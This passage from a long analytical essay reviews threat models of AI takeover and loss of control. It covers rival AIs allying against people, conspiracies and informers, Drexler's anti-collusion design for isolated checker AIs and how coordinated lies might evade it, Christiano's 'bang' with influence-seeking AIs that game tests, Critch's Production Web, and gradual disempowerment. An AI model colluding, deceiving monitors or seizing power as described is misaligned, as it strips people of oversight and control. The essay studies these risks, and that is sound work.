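where *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how well an outcome satisfies each AI, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ reflect their bargaining power. A simple sum can go badly wrong for the weaker party. If a tonne of steel makes as many staples as paperclips, and paperclips have a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, the successor will make nothing but paperclips. The staple AI would do better to insist on a fixed share of the steel. The AIs would therefore have to negotiate the successor's design in detail and check that nobody had tampered with it. Ruthenis accepts that each would have a chance to sabotage the work, but expects superintelligences to manage at least as well as people do with treaties.

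People couldn't sign this treaty, because in Ruthenis's scenario they don't know how to state human values exactly or check whether an agent has them. An AI that had solved this problem could explain the solution to them, but adding people to the treaty would leave a smaller share for every other party. The AI could also offer people a false solution they couldn't recognise as false.

Ruthenis thinks an alliance would probably form even without such advanced methods. He imagines a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to lead one nation into a trap if the other will protect his people. But the two nations' envoys meet each other much more often than they meet him. When he is absent, one side hints at his offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. The other side grows suspicious and soon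 makes a better offer than the tribe could. The nations divide the land, though neither feels any loyalty to the other.

History has examples of both. European states fought one another for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves. Siam lost territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies.

The comparison also assumes that AIs can communicate with one another far better than people can communicate with any of them. That may be true of agents that share a network, but it is less obvious for models that competing companies run behind their own security systems. A company can inspect its own model's weights and test the model thousands of times, while a rival's AI can do neither. An AI that understood such models much better than people do might overcome this disadvantage, but it would first need access to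 them.

Colossus and Guardian form this kind of alliance in fiction. Their builders meant them to oppose each other, but they end up ruling their builders together. If real AIs could do the same, a takeover could happen even if every AI had rivals. The AIs could still compete in everything else, as long as none of them sided with humanity.

### Informers and secret agreements

A member of an AI conspiracy could inform on the others in return for a reward, and a smaller reward might be enough if the conspiracy is large. Suppose *n* equally powerful AIs plan to take over and share the world equally, with a chance *p* of success, and that failure is worth nothing to them. If each values the whole world at 100, joining is worth 100 × *p* ÷ *n*. With a 60 per cent chance of success, joining is worth 30 to each of two conspirators but only 3 to each of twenty. In principle, people could win over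 a member of the larger conspiracy by promising it slightly more than 3 per cent of the world. A large conspiracy is also harder to keep secret. If each of twenty AIs has an independent 95 per cent chance of staying silent, there is only a 36 per cent chance that all twenty will.

The informer has to believe the promise, though, and people may not be able to bind a future government, or their own developers, to keep it. A small reward is also unlikely to tempt an AI with enormous ambitions. Ruthenis compares it to offering an AI two more paperclips while it is negotiating over a galaxy. The AIs may also reason alike, in which case either all of them would inform or none would. As far as the investigators could tell, no agent in the Hugging Face attack warned a person. This is only weak evidence about rival AIs, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and nobody had offered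 them a reward.

A dictator relies on the same fear of informers to prevent coups. Plotters have to recruit others, any of whom may report them. People could similarly forbid AIs to coordinate and encourage them to report one another. But supporters of the comparison concede that dictatorships tend to end in coups or revolutions eventually, so these measures alone might not keep people in control for very long. A conspiracy with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within fifty years. Sceptics think AIs would cooperate too well for the measures to matter much even at first.

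The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since his 2019 report on AI services that people can prevent collusion among AIs by arranging their work carefully. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of that report, examines when collusion would be a bad bet even for a superintelligence that cared only about itself. Drexler discusses "oracles", which answer questions but do not act as agents, and thinks people can readily prevent collusion among them.

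Suppose ten AI systems with different training each examine a design for faults. They work in isolation, have no memory of earlier jobs and earn a reward for finding faults that the others missed. Their honest answers will tend to agree because they all describe the same design, but false answers agree only if the systems choose the same lie. If each system picked at random from the same five lies, all ten would pick the same one about once in two million attempts.

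Ruthenis would dispute the word "random". He points out that two criminals who know each other well enough can invent the same alibi in separate cells. How well the protection works also depends on what people ask. If they ask only whether the design is safe and it isn't, the only possible lie is "yes", so dishonest systems can give the same answer without coordinating. Asking them to identify every weak point and explain how to test it gives them many more chances to contradict one another.

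When Drexler pressed this case in 2022, Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what people could do with them before stronger ones arrived. Drexler answered that people could use them to plan and test defences, and build those defences before stronger AIs arrived, so that later AIs could achieve little however they plotted. On this view, anti-collusion measures need to work only long enough for people to build the defences.

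Present-day software can collude without any agreement. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. The algorithms met repeatedly in a simulated market and could react to one another's past prices, which isolation and a lack of memory would prevent.

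Trivedi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that clever AIs would automatically ally. They regard cooperation as several parties settling on one of many possible stable arrangements, and they don't think greater ability makes this happen by itself. In their imagined example, AI booking systems reserve more restaurant tables than their users need, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables sit empty, even though every system does its job well.

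### When AIs fight or balance one another

Conspirators may also be tempted to betray one another early. Suppose two AIs would each have a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world if they waited and overthrew people together. If one attacks the other first, its chance rises to 60 per cent and its victim's falls to 10. If both attack, each has a 25 per cent chance, because the damage gives people a chance to stop them. Each AI does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 25 per cent instead of 50. They could avoid this outcome with an enforceable agreement, so whether they cooperate depends largely on whether they can verify one another's promises.

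If one of several AIs gets close to winning, the others have a reason to unite against it. In a December 2025 talk published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. An AI with 30 per cent of all power can defeat any one of seven rivals with 10 per cent each, but not all seven together.

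People might join the weaker side, as small states do in international politics. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity could keep some influence this way even if most of the AIs were misaligned. That influence would last only while humanity had something to contribute, such as control of power stations or chip factories, and while the AIs preferred its help to an agreement among themselves.

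### The ten per cent thought experiment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use their lag-attack-defence model to estimate whether one AI could eliminate its rivals, and they also ask whether people should want that to happen. They suppose that every new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers, and humanity will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They tentatively conclude that a large population is safer than a single victor.

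This conclusion holds only if a tenth of the AIs are enough to protect people, the AIs' chances of being aligned are largely independent, and people survive any war between the AIs. The table tests the first two assumptions by showing how often at least the required number of 100 equally powerful AIs are aligned. Each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned in all three columns.

| Aligned AIs needed to protect people | Independent chances | Partly shared flaw | Fully shared flaw |
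|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 98% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 of 100 | 55% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 of 100 | 0.2% | 20% | 10% |

In the middle column, there is an 80 per cent chance that a flaw in a shared training method misaligns every AI, and otherwise each AI has an even chance of being aligned. In the last column, either all 100 AIs are aligned or none are, so having 100 is no safer than having one.

If each AI's alignment is independent of the others', about a tenth of a large population will almost certainly be aligned. The population is then much safer than one AI if people need five allies, but much more dangerous if they need twenty, because a tenth would be too few. A shared flaw removes most of the benefit when a few allies would be enough. When people need many, however, correlation between the AIs helps, because they may all turn out to be aligned.

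How many aligned AIs people need depends mostly on whether defence is easier than attack. If one hostile AI could kill everyone with an engineered disease, the aligned AIs would have to stop every attempt. If they couldn't stop any, people in a world with 100 AIs would be safe only if all 100 were aligned. Even if each independently had a 99 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that all were would be only 37 per cent. If aligned AIs could detect such a disease and protect people from it, a few might be enough. Their power also matters more than their number, and AIs that spend resources on helping people may grow more slowly than others. If aligned AIs started with a tenth of all AIs' combined power and grew by 9 per cent a year while the rest grew by 10 per cent, their share would fall to about 4 per cent after a century.

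Rival AIs seem unlikely to be fully independent of one another. AI companies train their models on much of the same text, hire from the same group of researchers and copy one another's methods, so a mistake they all overlook could affect every major model. Copies of one model add almost no independent checks, because they probably share any flaw in its weights. Models from different companies would provide more protection if the companies used different training methods and looked for different faults.

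Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise the danger of war, in which humanity might become a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned. The table can be used to calculate how likely such a war would have to be to reverse their preference for a population of AIs. This calculation assumes that a single aligned AI would keep the peace and that people need five allies. If each AI's chance of being aligned is independent, the population is safer unless war kills everyone in about 90 per cent of the cases where enough AIs are aligned. With the partly shared flaw, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. With the fully shared flaw, any risk of a fatal war makes the single AI safer.

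### The strongest case for many AIs

A good case for a multipolar world need not depend on this thought experiment. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* compares a multipolar world with the kind of single power people might actually create. Such a power might make the wrong values permanent, and the chance to lead it would attract ruthless people. It would probably have fewer people checking its AI for deception than a whole industry would. Trying to create it could also start a war, because nuclear-armed states might attack before a rival gained permanent control. The essay also describes dangers of having many AIs, including cheap biological weapons and repeated takeover attempts, and argues only that people have given multipolar futures too little attention.

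A world with many AIs also gives developers more chances to learn. If the other AIs contained a misaligned one, developers could study it and train the next one differently, whereas a misaligned singleton would leave no second chance. This is a large advantage unless the first serious failure kills everyone.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* proposes building limits into the software and institutions that AIs use, rather than relying on rivalry alone for safety. One model is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets each component use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission for. Engineers have proved its isolation mathematically, and it protected autonomous vehicles from hackers in a challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each person might also have an AI representative to negotiate for them, and open-source representatives could read one another's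 code to check that each would keep its promises.

That last proposal would help people cooperate, but it would also give rival AIs the means of verification that Yudkowsky and Ruthenis fear. It is safer if people can check the code and the agreements as well as the AIs can, but checking becomes harder as the code and agreements grow more complicated.

### What competition does to values

Even if AIs reached a stable balance, it would still be unclear what they cared about. Bostrom's argument about hobbies suggests that competition would gradually eliminate any value that didn't help an AI grow. Millidge doubts this, because human values came out of harsh competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, which holds a group together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideals such as justice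 and charity.

Cooperation does best when the same parties expect to meet again. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 3 to each party, while a traitor gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round because nobody trusts it any more. If *d* is the chance that there will be another round each time, cooperation pays when

3 ÷ (1 − *d*) > 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

which means that *d* must be greater than one half. AIs could have long lives and excellent memories, so Millidge thinks they might cooperate better than people do. But he also describes how AI could remove the conditions that made human values useful.

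| What human values grew from | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | One AI becomes too strong for the others to punish |
| Gains from trade | Two AIs each want all available matter for a single purpose |
| A need to discourage cheating | AIs read one another's thoughts, so cheating becomes impossible |
| Separate individuals | AIs merge instead of trading |
| Limited ability to calculate | AIs work out exactly when betrayal pays, and need no general rule against it |

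Some of these changes could be welcome. A world where nobody can cheat may have little use for honour, but it would also have less fraud. The last change is more worrying. If an AI behaved well only after calculating that it should, it would stop as soon as the calculation came out differently.

Millidge's argument gives a better reason to expect AIs to treat one another decently than to expect them to treat people decently. In the repeated game, each party benefits from cooperating because the other can return a favour or punish a betrayal. AIs would lose this reason to cooperate with people if they no longer needed human work and people could not punish them. Humans evolved kindness through the same kind of competition and have often denied it to foreigners and animals, so AIs would need some further reason to extend their kindness to people.

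The balance might not last either. Millidge argues that empires stop growing largely because rulers must rely on generals and officials who have ambitions of their own. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Groups of AIs might then combine into much larger minds, as single cells once combined into animals. If joining the largest mind was always the best choice, the process would end in a singleton. Distance would limit how unified such a mind could be. One that surrounded a star would be several light-minutes across, so it could have only about one thought every few minutes, and parts of it sent to other stars might develop their own goals. Millidge also considers minds that merge for a while and then separate, as slime moulds do.

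Millidge expects a singleton formed this way to have broader values than one that began as a single AI, because it would have to offer something to every mind that joined. People would have a say in those values only if the other minds wanted them as members. He suggests that people could take part directly through brain-computer interfaces, but no existing device lets anyone exchange thoughts with an AI nearly as fast as AIs could exchange them with one another.

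## Loss of control with no AI in command

Several researchers have described how people could lose control even though no AI decides to take it. Companies, governments and ordinary users hand over one task after another to AI for sensible reasons, until they can no longer direct the world they live in. This differs from scenarios in which rival AIs ally against people or fight over the world, because in those each AI is trying to gain power.

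In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano told one story of this kind and another in which some AIs do seek power. He thought catastrophe would probably not come from a single powerful, malicious AI that surprised its makers, though he added that very fast progress would lead him to expect something closer to that.

In the story he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes society far better at reaching measurable goals than unmeasurable ones. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out that way whether electing her would help create the kind of society he wants. Police can likewise count complaints more easily than they can measure safety, and an AI assigned to reduce complaints might hide police mistakes or frighten people out of complaining.

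People would notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to find those measures, and they would have to judge that AI by something measurable. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most would lack a clear target, and that a country that slowed down alone would fall behind. Even experts might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

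In "going out with a bang", some of the AIs seek influence. Training searches through huge numbers of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking AI would score well because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour might only teach it to look good in tests. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

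These AIs would cooperate for as long as it benefited them. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could change that. A few automated systems would fail, putting others in situations unlike any in their training. Influence-seekers might then gain more by taking what they could than by following the rules. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. The same crisis would change all the AIs' incentives at once, so they could stop cooperating at the same time without a leader or a prior agreement.

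The "bang" still contains hostile agents, while the AIs in the "whimper" pursue badly chosen goals that people gave them. One reader objected that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would police one another. Another replied that many of China's military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without strong agreement among themselves.

The slow part might also be short. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano agreed with Carl Shulman that robot armies are an important part of the "bang", and suggested they might take over within about a year of people losing control of events.

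### Critch's Production Web

AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It involves only companies competing to produce more, with no influence-seekers waiting for a crisis.

1. Researchers publish a method that combines language with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that advises managers.
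2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that keep human managers fall behind.
3. The most automated companies, in sectors such as construction, materials and utilities, negotiate so fast that they increasingly trade with one another. With robot factories, they can soon supply everything they need. Critch calls this network the *Production Web*.
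4. One of them develops engineering software that improves the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their human workers, with very generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they used to audit. Goods are so cheap that nobody can convince a court that the companies harm consumers.
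6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them.
7. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

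Critch then changes the details, but all the versions end with human extinction. In one, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow so fast that stricter ones relax theirs or fall behind. A much quicker version begins with bargaining software that anyone can download. Within a year, automated organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day, and the public is delighted. Three of these organisations later agree to divide the Earth into sectors and cover it with factories.

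### Why replacing one company doesn't stop the process

Critch uses these variations to introduce the *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, a process that continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, which makes the process robust. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times and the group still ends up at the same place.

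In the Production Web, competitive pressure to produce drives companies to automate. If regulators closed the most reckless company, its customers would go to the next one. If a careful company refused to automate, it would lose business to companies that had, and the economy would automate almost as quickly as before. Critch notes that persuading a whole group to skip a restaurant can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind while the others go. Similarly, a rule that slows every company down may be easier to keep than one company's promise to slow down alone.

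War can work the same way. Critch imagines two countries that each build an AI system to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if they are ordered to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but each country would still rely on a threat to destroy the other.

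Such a process has no will, and Critch advises against treating it as an agent. It also isn't necessarily harmful. For example, he supports a proposal for regulators to compete to find ways to control AI, and this competition might protect people even as individual regulators came and went.

### Could an aligned company stay in business?

Christiano objected that competition explains less of the story than Critch thinks. An AI manager that serves its company's shareholders can automate, trade and reinvest as efficiently as any rival, and still give them their money when they ask for it. If drinking water ran short, it would put as much effort into securing water as into building factories. Competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why they stop using the proceeds for their owners. In his view, the AIs in Critch's story must already be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

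He also thinks that caring for people costs too little to decide the competition. In his example, owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He reckons that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share will have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is smaller still:

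10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.69

The owner would keep 69 per cent of their original share, and the economy would be vastly larger. Bostrom's hobbyists, who spend resources on things they value, would therefore decline very slowly as long as others respected their property.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that a board might knowingly give some of it up. At first the AI manager checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The manager warns that it will follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree to stop together, and competition law may even hinder an agreement. Small losses can add up. If each of 1,000 such changes preserved 99.9 per cent of the company's faithfulness to its owners, only about 37 per cent would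 remain.

Christiano saw an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants as a central example of misalignment, so he thought making individual AIs more faithful would prevent the disaster. Shulman added that governments could step in. The United States, China and a few other powers regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn those countries' leaders that they were about to die. Critch feared that each change would be too small to trigger that response.

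The two sides disagree mainly about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Critch accepts that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run, but thinks that careless companies could pull ahead early on. His best explanation is that waiting for people causes delay, so a board that meets weekly is a serious handicap if rivals close deals in seconds. But an aligned manager could act immediately and report afterwards, as long as the board could still reverse a mistake. Critch's story is therefore most convincing for decisions that are urgent and irreversible, such as military ones.

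They also disagree about whether companies and states would reach an agreement in time. In the same discussion, Critch put the chance of extinction through this kind of race at 10 per cent or more this century, against about 3 per cent for a world takeover by a single power. By 2024 he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that people would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI. These are personal judgements. Christiano thought the dynamics Critch described were too weak to matter unless aligning individual AIs turned out to be hard.

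### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition may also change what AIs are like. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued this in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as being that evolution will favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this may lead to human extinction.

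Natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever individuals vary, their descendants resemble them, and their traits affect how many descendants they leave. AI models differ, developers base new models on old ones, and people copy some models far more than others. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps a system spread, whether or not the system has feelings about it. An AI that flattered its users or made itself hard to replace might spread for that reason.

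Even a modest advantage can make such a trait common. If 1 per cent of AI systems have the trait and leave 10 per cent more successors than the others in each generation, they will make up half of all systems after about 48 generations. With a 1 per cent advantage, this takes about 460 generations, which would give people much longer to notice.

However, people do much of the selecting, and farmers have bred cattle to be docile. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for traits that buyers can't see or don't mind, such as a tendency to deceive someone other than the buyer. Competition doesn't always favour selfishness either, since Millidge traces human affection and fairness to the same kind of competition.

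### How economies, states and cultures depend on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from companies to society. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because economies, states and cultures can't function without them. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

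| | What it needs from people | What could replace them | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and AI companies that buy from one another | Wages, and influence over what companies produce |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and police | Taxes on AI profits, automated offices and forces | The power to withhold money or refuse orders |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | AI authors, companions and audiences | A limit on how harmful a successful idea can be |

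Workers' pay makes up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A coffee shop serves people coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies would have less reason to pay people and eventually less reason to sell to them. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include in their paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before machines can do everything, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

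People could still live on shares and other property. But England's landowners were very rich when the industrial revolution began, and they lost much of their power to entrepreneurs anyway. Owners of AI companies might have to defend their property against far more capable competitors.

States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. AI might put other governments in the same position. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force would remove that check, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

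An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could harm people and still keep spreading. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it. Users posted its conversations, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate it.

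The paper distinguishes *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer and safer than today but have little say in where society is going. In the absolute form, they can't reliably obtain food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses outbid them or because nobody maintains the supply chains they need.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

A state might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but people whose taxes once supported the state would depend on it for money, and the state would depend on the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. A state that protected people from manipulative AI culture would also gain power over what they could read and say.

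Companies that profited from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. None of this requires an AI to plan anything, because politicians want growth, companies want lower costs, and lonely people want companionship.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI representatives to argue for them. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because anyone who ignored the limits would gain an advantage. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

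### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. This is a fair criticism of treating every automated decision as a loss. Hiring a good lawyer doesn't disempower the client, because the client can dismiss the lawyer. A society that handed its courts, police and food supply to AI would likewise need a way to take them back, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that it wouldn't have one.

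Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared, because the remedies weaken as AI spreads. A strike, for example, is useless once companies don't need workers. That makes timing important. Workers could still strike effectively while machines did a tenth of the work, but perhaps not once machines did nine-tenths, and the paper doesn't establish at what point between the two people would lose their leverage.

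In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the theory on sociological grounds. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, as does the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating AI harms. People also organise, resist and change their minds, so he thinks a smooth loss of human power is unlikely. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can choose not to walk through. The expectation of very advanced AI might cause social upheaval before the AI arrived, much as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

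Jedlička is right that resistance plays a small part in the theory, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would make each of them less effective. An upheaval wouldn't necessarily help, because although a frightened public might force governments to slow AI down, a government might also be frightened into automating its army sooner. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt any single forecast, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

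### When many systems make the same mistake

In the Production Web, harm *emerges* from the way systems interact, and could emerge even if each system did what its owner asked. In a *correlated failure*, many systems go wrong at the same time because they share a flaw, and they needn't interact. If half the world's hospitals switched to a different model, a flaw in the old one would harm only the other half, but the same switch by half the companies in the Production Web would leave them competing as before.

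*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures by the agents' goals. In *miscoordination*, the agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. In *conflict*, their goals differ and they harm one another. In *collusion*, they cooperate when people don't want them to. Critch's companies are in conflict when they race one another, and come close to collusion when they divide the Earth. A shared mistake fits none of these categories well, because the agents might make it without interacting.

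Sharing a model can make sense for each user and still be bad overall. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that when decision-makers share a scoring rule that looks best to each of them, it can produce a worse overall outcome than less accurate but independent judgements. If every employer used the same hiring software, an applicant it misjudged might not find a job anywhere.

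Experiments on forecasting give some idea of how closely AI errors match. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of AI agents forecast the answers to fifty questions and compared their mistakes. The usual formula for how many independent forecasters a group is worth is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Agents running the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth

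10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. Adding more copies would hardly help, because with this correlation even a million of them would be worth only about 1.5. The ten agents together were right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone, but the margin of error was large enough to explain the difference.

Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests that similar training data, training methods and designs may be responsible. It also warns that the models had probably seen some of the answers in training. The measure exaggerates the resemblance, because it subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" every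 time would have an error correlation of 1, even if they did so only because neither knew the answers.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related point about difficulty. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

of them. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always answer correctly, and on the other half each has an independent 60 per cent chance. They still average 80 per cent, but they match on 76 per cent of the questions without sharing any flaw. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on what someone expected in the first place, and on which models and questions they chose.

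Whether models fail on the same cases may matter more for safety than why they do. A hospital that asks a second model to check the first gets little protection if both fail on the same hard cases, whether because they share training data or because the cases are difficult. But knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that make different predictions, though ordinary training often doesn't produce that variety unless developers aim for it. Variety would help with a shared flaw, but a question that no existing model can answer needs better models or human experts.

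These experiments make it more plausible that many AI systems would fail together, as in Christiano's "bang". But none of them tested what AIs would do in a crisis, so they give no evidence that the systems would then try to keep power.

### Is it a takeover?

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, describes a takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. He asks what AI empowerment and human disempowerment each mean, and under what conditions the first would lead to the second. The questions are separate because AI systems could become very powerful while people kept the final say, and people could lose their power without any AI gaining it.

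| | Does any AI seek power over people? | Do AI systems end up in control? | Do people lose control for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's "whimper" | Not as a goal | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's "bang" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production Web | Not necessarily | Yes, through companies | Yes |
| War between automated defences | No | No | Yes, everyone dies |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Yes, or institutions that run on AI | Yes |
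| Shared mistake | No | No | Only if the damage is beyond repair |

The "bang" is clearly a takeover. The accidental war leaves no AI in charge of anything, so it clearly does not count as one. Whether the other slow scenarios count depends on how "seize" is defined. The Production Web is a different kind of disaster if a takeover requires an AI that tries to gain power, but it is a takeover if AI systems only have to end up irreversibly controlling the future against human wishes.

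"Against human wishes" is also hard to apply when people agreed to every step. Critch's board members chose to hold fewer meetings, but none of them chose extinction and all of them wished the other boards would slow down, so their individual choices conflicted with what they wanted overall. People in a comfortable form of relative disempowerment might not object at all, like the citizens under Asimov's Machines, who don't know what they have lost. If they knew, approved and could still change their minds, they would have delegated their power rather than lost it.

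*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and not defined by any single event. Without such an event, it is hard to know when to act. Forbin learned that he had lost control when Colossus fired a missile, but the board of an automated company might find out only when it gave an order and the company did not carry it out.

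## Comprehensive AI services: superhuman ability without a single agent

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of services, each with a limited job, so that nobody would need to build one agent that does everything. Drexler calls this model *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. He thinks such a world could be safer than one with a superintelligent agent. Critch, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, also describe worlds full of capable AI with no single agent in charge, but they expect people to lose control of them.

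Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the text between 2016 and 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was responding to work, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that treats an advanced AI as a mind with goals for the world. In his view, people picture AI this way because the only high intelligence they know belongs to minds, which evolved to guide animals through life. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, compares intelligence with physical abilities. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately.

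### What a service is

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, writes that a service delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person, because a good translation can depend on all of them. It would use this knowledge to translate a text and then stop. The system's goal and resources are limited, but its knowledge can be as broad as the task requires.

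Drexler also separates learning from competence, which go together in people. A trained model can do its job without learning as it goes, as self-driving cars do. A car that learned only from its own journeys would improve very slowly. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour and send their records to the manufacturer, it gets the equivalent of more than eleven years of continuous driving. The manufacturer can train a new version on all the records, test it and send it to every car. Each car acts as an agent when it steers through traffic, but no car redesigns itself, so the manufacturer has a fixed product to test before release.

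The collection becomes comprehensive once it includes a service that creates new ones. If a client wants something that no existing service can do, a development service trains a new system or combines existing ones. The collection as a whole can then handle any task, although no single service can handle them all. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a single system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Drexler intends "comprehensive" in CAIS to be as broad as "general" in AGI.

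### Research without a self-improving mind

Drexler accepts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but rejects the usual assumption that it would happen inside one system that keeps rewriting itself. AI research consists of many jobs, such as inventing training methods, searching for good network designs, writing tests and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. Programs were already finding better network designs in 2017. If AI can eventually speed up every human task, it can speed up every research task too, and each improvement improves the tools used in the next round of research.

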